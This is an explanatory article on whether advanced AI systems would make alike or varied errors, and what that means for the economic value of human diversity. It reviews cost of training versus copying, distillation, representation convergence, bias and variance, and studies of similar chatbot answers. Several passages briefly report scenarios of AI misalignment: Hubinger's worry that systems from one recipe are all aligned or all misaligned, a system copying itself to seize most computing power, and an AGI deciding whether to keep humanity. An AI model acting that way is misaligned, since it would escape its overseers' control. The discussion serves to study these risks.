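# Would advanced AI systems be identical or diverse, and what would human differences add to an economy run mostly by AI?

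## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Several companies are trying to build it, and economists have started to model an economy in which it does most of the thinking. In such an economy, it matters how similar the AI systems are, because if a bank, its auditor and its regulator all consult systems that make the same mistake, nobody catches it. People make different mistakes from machines and from one another. Some writers conclude that people would therefore be worth keeping in the economy, as independent judges and as a reserve in case something unexpected happens. Others reply that builders could make AI systems more varied than people, and more cheaply.

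In November 2026, AI systems are strong at long tasks whose results a program can check, and weaker at work that calls for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the non-profit evaluator METR that the skills models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

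For an everyday statement of the case for people, take MMM Law's *Don't Be Blinded by the Gleaming Promise of AGI*, a law firm's commentary. A company that clones its most brilliant engineer a hundredfold, the argument runs, gets a workforce with one way of thinking and one set of blind spots. Spelled out, the argument has four claims:

1. *Likeness.* Advanced AI systems will be much alike.
2. *Uncertainty.* The future holds uncertainty that no intelligence removes.
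3. *Difference.* People differ from AI systems, and from one another, in ways that help with that uncertainty.
4. *Value.* Human diversity therefore has economic value, even where AI is better at every task.

The words "alike" and "value" each have several meanings, and the argument can look better than it is if a reader slides between them.

### Models, weights and copies

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI *model* as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. The leading models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that pass signals to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*. In training, the network produces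 an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned.

A model's *architecture* is its general design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and what each one computes. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most for the task. Two models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

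An AI *system* is one or more models plus other components, such as an interface, a content filter or a store of notes. A running *copy* is a set of weights loaded onto chips and doing a job. One model can run as thousands of copies at once. The weights usually stay fixed after release, according to an OECD definition reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). So when a copy learns something while working, it usually keeps that information in notes outside the weights, and the other copies don't have it until someone shares the notes.

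Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the result is a file, and copying it takes only storage and a network connection. Running each copy still costs money for chips and electricity. If training cost $300 million, that would come to $300,000 per copy for a thousand copies, or $300 per copy for a million. A surgeon's skill can't be copied this way. It lies in the connections of one brain, which nobody can read out and write into another, so each new surgeon needs as many years of training as the last.

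*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, builds this asymmetry into a model of competing firms. A firm can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price per copy, but the number of human workers of each type is fixed. Workers in fixed supply can earn a *scarcity rent*, meaning pay above the minimum needed to get them to do the work. AI skill earns none, because any extra pay would increase the supply of copies.

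These costs also give builders a reason to make similar AI systems, because another copy of a good model costs almost nothing beyond the chips to run it, while building a separate model of the same quality is very expensive.

### Alike in what respect?

Two AI systems can resemble each other in at least seven respects.

| Alike in | What the two systems share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
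| Weights | The same learned numbers, which makes them copies of one model | Instructions, notes, and so answers |
| Architecture | The same general design | Everything they have learned |
| Training data | The same or overlapping examples | The weights that came out of training |
| Internal representations | Similar inner patterns for the same things, such as a face or a word's meaning | The particular weights that produce the patterns |
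| Errors | Mistakes on the same questions, in the same direction | The causes of the mistakes |
| Goals | The ends they work towards | Knowledge and skill |
| Accumulated memory | The same records of past work | The model that reads the records |

Two neural networks can have different weights and still behave identically. Suppose a network has two neurons. The first multiplies the input by 3 and the second passes it on unchanged. The output is twice the first neuron's result plus five times the second's, so an input of 4 gives 2 × 12 + 5 × 4 = 44. Swapping the neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), but every input still gives the same output, so no user could tell the two networks apart.

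In a hypothetical case closer to practice, four transformers answer the same ten tax questions. A1 and A2 are copies of one model, which learned from a textbook that gets the rules behind questions 3 and 7 wrong. B is a separate model that learned from the same textbook. C learned from a different textbook, which gets the rules behind questions 1 and 9 wrong. Last month a client corrected A2 on question 3, and A2 keeps a note of the correction. A1 and B now miss questions 3 and 7, A2 misses only 7, and C misses 1 and 9.

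A1 and A2 make different errors even though their weights are identical. B has different weights from A1 but makes the same errors, so a client who checks A1's answer to question 3 against B's will find that they agree and will file a wrong return. A1 and C have the same architecture and both score eight out of ten, but they share no mistakes. A1, B and C would rank equally by score, but of these only C is useful for checking A1.

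The argument about people depends on how similar AI systems' errors are. Shared weights, designs and data matter because they tend to produce shared errors, though the tax example shows that they need not. Similarity in goals is the subject of a related debate. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that advanced systems will probably be alike in whether their goals match what their makers intended.

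### Three meanings of "valuable"

Human diversity might be *useful to society* by raising output, catching errors or preventing disasters, regardless of who gets paid. It might *earn people wages*. Or people might *value it for its own sake*.

The benefit a person provides can easily differ from what others will pay for it. An engineer whose odd hunch prevents one dam failure in fifty years benefits everyone downstream, but no employer collects enough of that benefit to pay her for it. Chess is the opposite case, because human players add nothing to the search for the best move, yet audiences still pay to watch them. A person working with a chess program now plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone, according to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* on the website If Anyone Builds It. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects AGI to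 widen such gaps: the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero while its benefit stays immense, and a scarce or monopolised input may fetch a high price while it makes people worse off. Ruan would therefore treat price and profit as only partial signals and measure value by what a thing adds to people's lasting capability to flourish.

Whether usefulness turns into pay depends largely on two relations. A *substitute* replaces something and lowers its value. A *complement* makes it more useful and raises its value. Imas and colleagues give an example that contains both. Their small economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer the reverse, and a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

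L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A low score in either skill pulls the harmonic mean down, so a coder alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer alone. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*, an ability that the team has and no member has alone. A machine that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than any one person in this economy but less competent than the mixed team.

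When the writers arrive, the coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, in units where one AI copy costs 1 to run, although their coding has not improved, so the writers are complements to the coders. The economists then add AI copies that match the average person working alone. All fourteen people keep their jobs and the mixed human teams remain competitive, but the copies act as substitutes at the market level: they increase output and lower its price, which cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90. The economists stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not a forecast. Still, the example shows that human differences can stay useful while the wage for them falls, so anyone who makes the value claim has to say whether they mean usefulness or wages.

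### What would break each claim

Likeness would be false if AI systems became diverse without anyone designing them to be. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that there will be many AIs with different strengths, because most important work depends on knowledge as much as on computing power, and knowledge in one field does not convert into knowledge in another. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), variety does not come automatically, because systems that learn from the scientific literature also absorb its fashions and omissions, but builders can create it by using different training texts, architectures, learning algorithms and starting assumptions. If AI systems are alike today only because nobody has ordered different ones, then likeness is true but does little to support the case for people, since the first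 buyer who needs variety can commission it. The argument needs the stronger claim that AI systems would still make similar errors even if someone paid to make them differ.

The argument requires *irreducible uncertainty*, and one way it could fail is that much of what looks unknowable may become knowable with more data, computing power or intelligence. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people have held a monopoly on "unknown unknowns", where they rely on bodily experience and intuition. But the paper also describes AI as extending what anyone can measure, so the range of unknown unknowns may shrink.

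The claim can also undermine the case for human judgement, because the more unpredictable the future is, the less anyone's judgement about it is worth. No intelligence can predict a fair roulette wheel, and neither can a group of people with varied backgrounds. People could still help in a pure surprise by already having a stock of varied skills and habits when it comes. Evidence that they have this stock is not evidence that they forecast better, or the reverse.

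*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) provides some evidence for difference. It found that the theories AI systems proposed clustered in a core, without the outliers and spread of human theories. The researchers offer one possible explanation, which is that the models already draw on much the same huge body of text, so an additional model brings less independent information than an additional scientist does. They caution that a theory can be distinctive and have no scientific value. Someone who answers at random, for example, would differ from every AI system without being useful. So the difference claim fails if human peculiarities turn out to be mostly noise, or if AI systems already cover whatever is useful in them.

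It also fails if people grow alike. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that scientists already pass through similar institutions, textbooks and publication systems. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes humans whom an AGI keeps as emergency problem-solvers. A commenter on the essay points out that if the AGI controls these people tightly enough to be safe from them, it may destroy the flexibility it keeps them for.

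The value claim is stronger than the claim that people would still have work. Comparative advantage already gives economists a reason to expect some work for people who are worse at everything, because it is more efficient to leave them the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest and let machines do what they do best. But this would be just as true if all people were identical, so for the value claim to hold, diversity has to add something more.

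The value claim also doesn't follow from the other three without a further premise, that no cheaper source of the same help exists. If Anyone Builds It disputes this premise, arguing that even if a superintelligence benefits from varied perspectives, it could design a range of AI minds that is far more diverse than humanity and uses far less energy. The argument concerns an AI deciding whether to keep humanity at all, but an ordinary buyer would compare costs in the same way. Say an insurer wants second opinions whose errors are independent of its main AI system's. A human expert charges $200 for each. A new model that errs independently costs $300 million to build and a cent per opinion to run, so it becomes cheaper after about 1.5 million opinions. On these invented figures, people would keep only the small markets, and they would lose those too if the model's owner could sell copies to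 many kinds of client. People would keep this work for longer if nobody could build a model with the required independence.

One reply is that such calculations leave out what people may become. In *The Value of Being Human*, Johar argues that nobody can list future human capacities, so valuing people by their present measurable skills will misjudge their worth, much as ignoring unknown possibilities would misprice a financial option. But nobody can list the future capacities of AI systems either, so this uncertainty favours people over AI only if people could supply something, when it was needed, that no builder could produce in time.

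## What would make advanced AI systems alike or different

An insurer can rent a second AI system whose errors are independent of the first's only if someone has found it worthwhile to build one. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, argued that the first AGI systems would probably be very similar to one another.

Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be alike because training one costs much more than running copies of it. Adapting a trained system to a new job also costs much less than training another, so most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent a copy than to compete. Those who do compete, such as a government that distrusts a rival state's AI, will use the method that has already worked, because a failed training run wastes so much money. Later generations will also be alike, since developers will use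 the first system to help build the next, or at least keep to similar methods. Smaller groups that take more risks will eventually be able to afford a system as good as the first, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of it.

His main concern was that advanced systems would be alike in *alignment*, the match between a system's goals and its makers' intentions. He argued that if every advanced system comes from one recipe, they will all be aligned or all be misaligned, so nobody can count on good AI systems to restrain bad ones. The same reasoning would apply to ordinary mistakes that come from the recipe.

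One commenter on Hubinger's post replied that "homogeneous" means little without saying in what respect. The commenter expected AI systems to share learning algorithms but differ in the data developers use for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit a model for a job. Cost and imitation are reasons to expect similar algorithms, but similar algorithms don't imply similar goals. Hubinger answered that if a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only directs it to one of them and doesn't change its goals. The commenter asked whether this was true of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Hubinger said he had in mind later systems that pursue their own goals more coherently, and that he was quite unsure.

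Another commenter predicted "homogeneous learning algorithms, heterogeneous trained models". Once people see that an expensive training run has worked, somebody will pay to repeat it, and fine-tuning may change a model enough to make it effectively a different one. On this view, in the terms of the earlier table, the systems would have similar architectures but different weights and errors. The case for human judgement depends on their weights and errors being similar too.

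The commenter who asked "homogeneous in what?" also thought that people are more alike than AI systems will be. A very long process of evolution produced one basic human design, and billions of people are near-copies of it, with a little genetic mixing at each birth. Parents try to raise children who behave as they do, and all children grow up in broadly similar surroundings. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3 had almost nothing in common in their training. This is a good reason not to assume that people are more varied than AI systems. But AlphaFold and GPT-3 do different jobs, and a buyer who wants a second opinion on a protein's shape needs two systems that do the same job and make different mistakes.

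### The price of a second model

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each running copy needs four chips. When training ends, the same chips can run 25,000 copies. If ten industries want AI, training a separate model for each would occupy the chips for 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If fine-tuning takes two days per industry, the developer can adapt the first model to all ten in twenty days.

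If training a specialised model from scratch costs $500 million and fine-tuning a general one costs $10 million, hospitals would need more than $490 million in extra benefit from their own model to justify training it. If it added $5 more value than the fine-tuned one to each of 20 million consultations a year, recovering the extra cost would take about five years, and by then newer general models would probably have overtaken it.

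The number of separately trained models depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. As an invented example, suppose one generation of AI models earns its developers $6 billion in total after running costs, shared equally. If each developer spends $500 million on training, the market can support twelve of them. If training costs $3 billion, it can support two. Price competition lowers both numbers by shrinking total earnings, while market growth raises them. Hubinger's prediction about renting has held only in part so far. Most firms that use advanced AI rent it, but several companies train leading models of their own.

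Some developers will also build for reasons other than profit. A government may fund a national model that loses money so that no foreign company can cut off the AI its hospitals use. This adds a developer, but if Hubinger is right about imitation, it may not add much variety, because a state that wants security has good reason to choose the proven method.

*Open-weight* models make AI systems more diverse in some ways and more alike in others. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and further train them. A hospital can fine-tune such a model on its own records without paying $500 million, and a thousand organisations can end up with a thousand different sets of weights. But all the variants start from the same model, and each keeps that model's errors unless the new examples happen to correct them.

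### Copying the best worker

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working emulation of it, or "em", on a computer. An em could be copied for little more than the cost of the hardware, so few employers would pay for the second-best lawyer when another copy of the best is available at the same price. Competition would make most workers copies of a small number of people, with the copies of each person forming a large clan.

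The selection that Hanson described for people also applies to AI systems, where it works on weights and notes and requires no brain scan. If a firm runs a hundred AI bookkeepers with the same weights but different notes, and one does much better work than the others, the firm can copy that one's notes to the rest overnight.

Copies begin to differ again as soon as they start work, however. One copy may spend a year on shipping claims and another on crop insurance, each collecting notes on its own cases. If developers let the weights change during work (*continual learning*), the copies' weights will also diverge. Hanson expected ems to grow less alike with experience too.

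How far copies of an AI drift apart depends on whether sharing what each one learns is worth the cost. If a new lesson costs $100 to check and pass on, and is worth 50 cents to each copy that receives it, sharing it is worth $5,000 in a fleet of 10,000 copies but only $50 in a fleet of 100, so only the owner of the larger fleet will share it. Large fleets will therefore share general lessons and keep separate only those that are useful in a few places. If a lesson is wrong and the check misses it, the whole fleet will learn the same mistake.

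Copying the best worker is also a poor way to build a team. Suppose the best software tester finds eight of ten faults, and a copy of it finds the same eight. A weaker tester finds only five, but those include the two that the best one misses, so together they find all ten. An employer who ranks testers individually, instead of measuring what teams find, will buy copies of the best tester and miss those two faults.

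### Shared data and inherited answers

Two developers who never copy each other's weights can still produce similar models. Much of the text that language models learn from is public, and developers who want as much text as possible collect the same websites, books and code. They also hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and test their models on the same questions. If a popular reference site gives the wrong dose for a drug and a hundred other sites repeat it, every developer's models are likely to learn the error.

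Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, because a strong model can write worked answers faster than people. Researchers call it *distillation* when a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a teacher gets 10% of questions wrong. Each of two students gives the teacher's answer on a random 80% of questions. On the other 20% it works out its own answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each student is then wrong on 10% of questions overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question 1% of the time. But where the teacher is wrong, each student is wrong with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and where the teacher is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Both are therefore wrong on

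0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068

or 6.8% of questions, nearly seven times as many as for independent students. A client who compares the two students' answers sees two separately trained models with identical scores, and has no way of telling from the scores that they had the same teacher.

Private data makes AI systems less alike. A hospital's records, a bank's history of fraud and a factory's maintenance logs are not on the public web, so a model trained on them has information that other models lack. Each developer also has its own records of how customers use its products. Developers differ, too, in how they train models to behave well. One pays doctors to grade answers and another uses a program to check them, so one model learns to be cautious and the other to be exact.

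How much private data sets models apart depends on how much it shapes their behaviour. If a model trains on a trillion words of public text and then a hundred million words of a bank's records, the bank supplies 0.01% of its training text. Those records may still determine how the model assesses a suspicious payment, since developers usually fine-tune last and focus on the task at hand. They are unlikely to change its answers about history or chemistry. Two banks' models may therefore differ on fraud, where the banks' records differ, but make the same mistakes about kinds of events that neither bank has recorded.

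### Whether better models converge

The forces described so far depend on what developers choose. Another argument is that good models will become alike even if developers choose differently, because they are all models of the same world.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, named after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. A network's *representation* of a picture or a sentence is the list of numbers that its inner units produce in response. According to the hypothesis, different networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because pictures and text are both shadows of the same reality.

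The researchers tested this with captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language network represents most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to the ten pictures. Three matches would give a score of 0.3. The average score rose as the language models got better, but it reached only about 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement partly hidden by noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain.

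A score of 0.16 is far above chance. If there are 1,000 pictures, two networks with nothing in common would match on about one neighbour in a hundred, for a score of 0.01. But the score also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,000 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photo of a spaniel are likely to be other dogs, which both networks can recognise. Among a million pictures, the nearest neighbours are other spaniels in the same pose and the same light, and a caption like "a spaniel on a beach" contains nothing about the light. Agreement in a small collection may therefore mean only that both networks have learned the same broad categories. Some other measures of likeness also tend to rise simply because networks get larger, so a test should compare each score with the score the same two networks get when the pairs are shuffled.

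Huh and his colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are better able to find those few. Networks also tend toward simple solutions among those that fit. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) examined this last tendency through the *effective rank* of what networks learn, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use to describe their inputs. A network could describe faces along a thousand unrelated directions, but if nearly all the differences it records lie along twenty of them, its effective rank is about twenty.

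Some researchers attribute the preference for simplicity to the network's architecture. A network with random weights, before any training, is more likely to compute a simple rule than a complicated one. On this view, different starting weights and training settings would make only small differences to the trained model, which is one argument for expecting models with the same architecture to be similar.

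Learners that share a preference for simple rules can make the same errors without ever interacting. For example, infinitely many rules produce sequences that begin 2, 4, 6, 8, but two learners that prefer simple rules will both predict 10 next. If the true rule gives 11, both will be wrong in the same way. A person who prefers simple rules will also predict 10, so a shared bias towards simplicity does not by itself distinguish people from machines.

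Convergence on an accurate picture of the world would also be a weaker argument for the value of human differences than it first appears. If all AI systems agree on the melting point of iron because they are all right, nobody needs a dissenting opinion. The case for outside judgement depends on the systems making the same mistakes. They could still do so if they converge on what their data have in common and the data share a gap. Written records, for example, contain more about the illnesses that doctors recognise than about those they miss, and a perfect model of the records would have the same gap.

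### Whether larger models vary less

There is a related argument that uses a standard formula from statistics. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, with different random starts and different samples of data. The average squared error of the predictions splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the distance from the average prediction to the truth. *Variance* measures how far the separate models' predictions scatter around their average. *Noise* is randomness in the data that no model can predict.

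Say a house sells for $300,000, and five separately trained models predict $318,000, $319,000, $320,000, $321,000 and $322,000. Their average is $320,000, so in thousands of dollars the bias is 20, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is 2. The five models share nearly all of their error. A buyer who consults all five would see them agree on roughly $320,000 and wrongly take that as a sign of accuracy.

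Experiments from 2020 onwards found that as neural networks grew, variance rose to a peak and then fell, so separately trained large networks gave more similar predictions than medium-sized ones. The older view in statistics was that variance keeps rising with model size, because large models learn the accidents of their particular sample. The newer finding gives some support to the view that advanced AI systems will be alike.

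Some of the analysis assumes that the amount of data and the number of measurements in each example grow together in a fixed ratio, and variance falls only when that ratio is on one side of a threshold. A small amount of variance remained even at the largest sizes, on the order of one thousandth in one analysis. Nobody has worked out how much variance it takes for differences between two models to matter in practice.

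How alike two models' errors are depends on the ratio of variance to squared bias, so larger models can vary less and still share a smaller fraction of their error. For example, if a small model type has a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 100, a fifth of its error is specific to each trained model. If a larger type has a squared bias of 25 and a variance of 25, half of its error is specific to each model. But if the larger type had a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 1, almost all its error would be shared. To find out which case is real, researchers have to measure how fast bias and variance fall relative to each other as models grow.

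Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, define *incoherence* as variance divided by error. At 0, a model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes are random. They report that both bias and variance fall as models get larger, but their proportions change. The longer leading models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size differed between experiments, and in several the larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

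The Anthropic researchers measured how one model's results vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly, so their finding doesn't settle whether different models err alike. The formula measures how different models vary when it is applied to separate training runs. But the finding does bear on the use of many copies of one model. If the model's answers are scattered but right on average, a user can run it a hundred times and take the average. If the model is biased, that average will be biased too. Running more copies removes only the random part of the error, so the user needs a source with a different bias to detect the rest.

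### One dominant system or many

The number of AI companies does not determine how varied AI systems are, though writers often discuss variety together with concentration of power. A hundred companies could build nearly identical systems, while a single company could make its own very different from each other.

| | Systems make similar errors | Systems make different errors |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | One developer runs millions of copies of one model | One developer trains many specialised models in different ways |
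| **Many owners** | Many firms use variants of one open-weight model, or follow one recipe | Rival firms train different kinds of model on different data |

Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many organisations would use AI in a slow and gradual transition, with no single winner, and that their systems would still have basically the same structure and alignment.

Some people expect a single owner, or a single AI, because the most capable system could copy itself until it occupied most of the world's computing power, leaving its rivals few chips to run on. For that to happen, the system would have to be better at nearly everything, the owners of the chips would have to sell or lose control of them, and its lead would have to last long enough. *Understanding AI* argues that many AIs will have different strengths, which is a reason to doubt the first condition.

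Even if many owners remain, competition may make their AI systems similar. One commenter on Hubinger's post compared rival AI systems to the armed forces of the Second World War. American, Japanese and Soviet fighter planes resembled one another because each had to beat the others at the same job. The armed forces were also similar overall, since each needed fighters, trucks and battleships. By this analogy, rival AI systems would resemble one another, but each would contain a variety of parts.

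Another commenter pointed out that the conclusion depends on what one compares. Fighter planes are much alike, but vehicles in general are extremely varied. The comparison matters when AI systems check each other's work. An AI system that audits accounts may resemble rival auditing systems more than it resembles the system that keeps the accounts, and its differences from the bookkeeping system help it catch that system's errors. Two auditing systems from rival firms are likely to be weaker checks on each other. If developers fine-tune one general model for both jobs, the auditing and bookkeeping systems will also share most of their background knowledge.

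Buyers also have little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety that benefits others. Suppose ten hospitals can choose between model A, which is right in 95% of cases, and model B, which is right in 94%. Each hospital does best by choosing A. All ten then get the same 5% of cases wrong, and a second opinion from another hospital repeats the mistake. If five hospitals used B, and B made its errors on different patients, a second opinion from a hospital using the other model would catch nearly every mistake. But a hospital that switched to B would make more errors on its own patients, while much of the benefit would go to patients elsewhere.

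In 2026, proponents of diverse AI argued that the future of AI is "many, not one". They expect major discoveries to come from groups of different AI systems working together, because such groups search more widely, take longer to settle on an answer and let some members pursue unpopular approaches. The usefulness of such groups would give developers a motive to build varied systems, though one company could own them all.

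### Making AI systems differ on purpose

Builders have a range of methods, and the cheap ones change the least.

| Method | What it changes | What the systems still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give copies different instructions or roles | Emphasis and style, and sometimes conclusions | The weights, with their gaps | Almost nothing |
| Give copies different notes and documents | The facts available on the job | The weights, with their gaps | Collecting and checking the documents |
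| Fine-tune on different examples | Some habits and knowledge | Most of what the first training taught | The examples and some extra training |
| Train from scratch on different data or with a different design | All the weights | Whatever the data and methods have in common | A full training run, perhaps for a weaker model |
| Combine models from several developers | The weights and the developers' choices | Public text and common methods | Renting each model and reconciling the answers |

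Telling one copy of a model to act as a cautious accountant and another as a bold investor will produce different advice on a merger. But if the model has learned a tax rule wrongly, both copies will use the wrong rule. Different instructions help when the model has relevant knowledge that it would not otherwise have brought up.

Training from scratch can make models differ much more, but it lowers their quality. If a developer splits its training data in two and trains one model on each half, the models will have different gaps, and each will know less than a model trained on all the data. The split is worthwhile only if the two models working together make up for what each has lost. A developer can avoid the loss by finding new data, such as records from places where nobody has collected them before, but then has the expense of collecting it.

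A builder can also reward difference directly during training. A simple rule is

reward = quality + λ × distance

where *distance* measures how far an answer is from the answers that other models give, and λ (lambda) sets how much distance counts. Take three proposals for a new battery. The conventional one has a quality of 9 and a distance of 1, an unusual one has 7 and 5, and a nonsensical one has 1 and 10. With λ at 0, the conventional proposal wins with 9. With λ at 1 the scores are 10, 12 and 11, and the unusual proposal wins. With λ at 2 they are 11, 17 and 21, and the reward goes to nonsense. The builder can prevent this by rejecting every answer below a minimum quality, but then needs a reliable way to judge the quality of strange answers, which is harder than judging ordinary ones.

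Another method, called *boosting*, trains a second model to focus on the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first model misses 100 of 1,000 practice questions. The builder trains the second with each missed question counted ten times, so the missed questions make up 53% of the total weight (1,000 of 1,900) instead of 10%. The second model will probably be worse than the first overall but much better on those questions, which is what a buyer wants from a model that checks the first one's work.

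Boosting trains new models to correct the errors of earlier ones, so the builder must first know which answers were wrong. Any method that measures whether two models' errors are independent also requires known correct answers. People have these answers or can produce them for tax returns and software faults, but not for a kind of financial crisis that has never happened. In that case, a builder can only vary the data and designs and hope that some of the resulting models are right when the others are wrong.

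## How alike today's AI models are

Since 2025, several research teams have measured how similar language models are. Some compared models' responses to open-ended requests, where many answers are good. Others compared models' mistakes on questions with a known answer. Similar mistakes matter more to the case for human judgement, since two models that both answer "oak" when asked to name a tree are not wrong. But similar open-ended answers are also a drawback, because a company that asks five models for product ideas and gets the same idea from each gains nothing from the last four.

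### Similar wording

To compare texts automatically, researchers pass each one through an *embedding* model, which turns it into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists, a and b, is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Two sentences with the same meaning score close to 1, and two on unrelated subjects score close to 0.

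In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this score to compare models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They tested more than 70 models, reported 25 in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word.

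Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional chart. The answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They also tested eleven other topics chosen in advance, such as love, travel and silence. They found that the flat chart hides most of the differences between answers. An embedding contains over a thousand numbers, and reducing it to two kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three standard methods of grouping the full embeddings all found more than two groups, with counts from 4 to 52 depending on the method and topic.

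However, the number of groups can rise without the answers being varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) and the weaver in 13.6%. They then labelled 2,150 answers from the earlier study's own data, where the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but mainly because the second cluster was so small. One metaphor dominated, and many others appeared rarely. Some of the rare ones came from models that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85%.

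Of the twelve topics, time was the one on which individual models varied their answers least, so the results for time exaggerate how alike models are in general.

### Why the baseline changes the verdict

Whether 0.8 is a high score depends on what answers with nothing special in common would score. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to *different* requests as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that measurement and got a median of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extremely high.

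But any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Two school essays on the French Revolution resemble each other more than either resembles an essay on frogs, even if the pupils disagree, because both mention Paris, the king and the guillotine. The useful comparison is between answers to the same request that contain different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers by idea in two ways, first by grouping their embeddings and then by having a language model read them. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second.

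| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | not given | 61% |

The 61% comes from a run in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. It is two to three times the figure in the row above, so the answers are more alike than the request alone would make them, but by much less than the first comparison suggested. The averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models also look less striking, because the lower end is about the score for a river and a thief.

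This stricter baseline may be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues took their different-idea pairs from models' answers, so if all models share a style, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the sameness they were trying to measure. Human answers to the same requests would settle this. The researchers ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have commonly used the river as a metaphor for time since the ancient Greeks, so a crowd of people might favour it nearly as heavily as the models do.

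Part of the dispute is over wording. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues already describe the comparison with other requests only as a reference for the scale, and call the two groups regions of a flat projection.

Another of their measurements suggests that models keep some individuality. They pooled the 1,250 answers to a request, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that about 8 models had written them. That number would be 1 if each model had a style entirely its own and, as Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 varied human writers.

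### Similar choices

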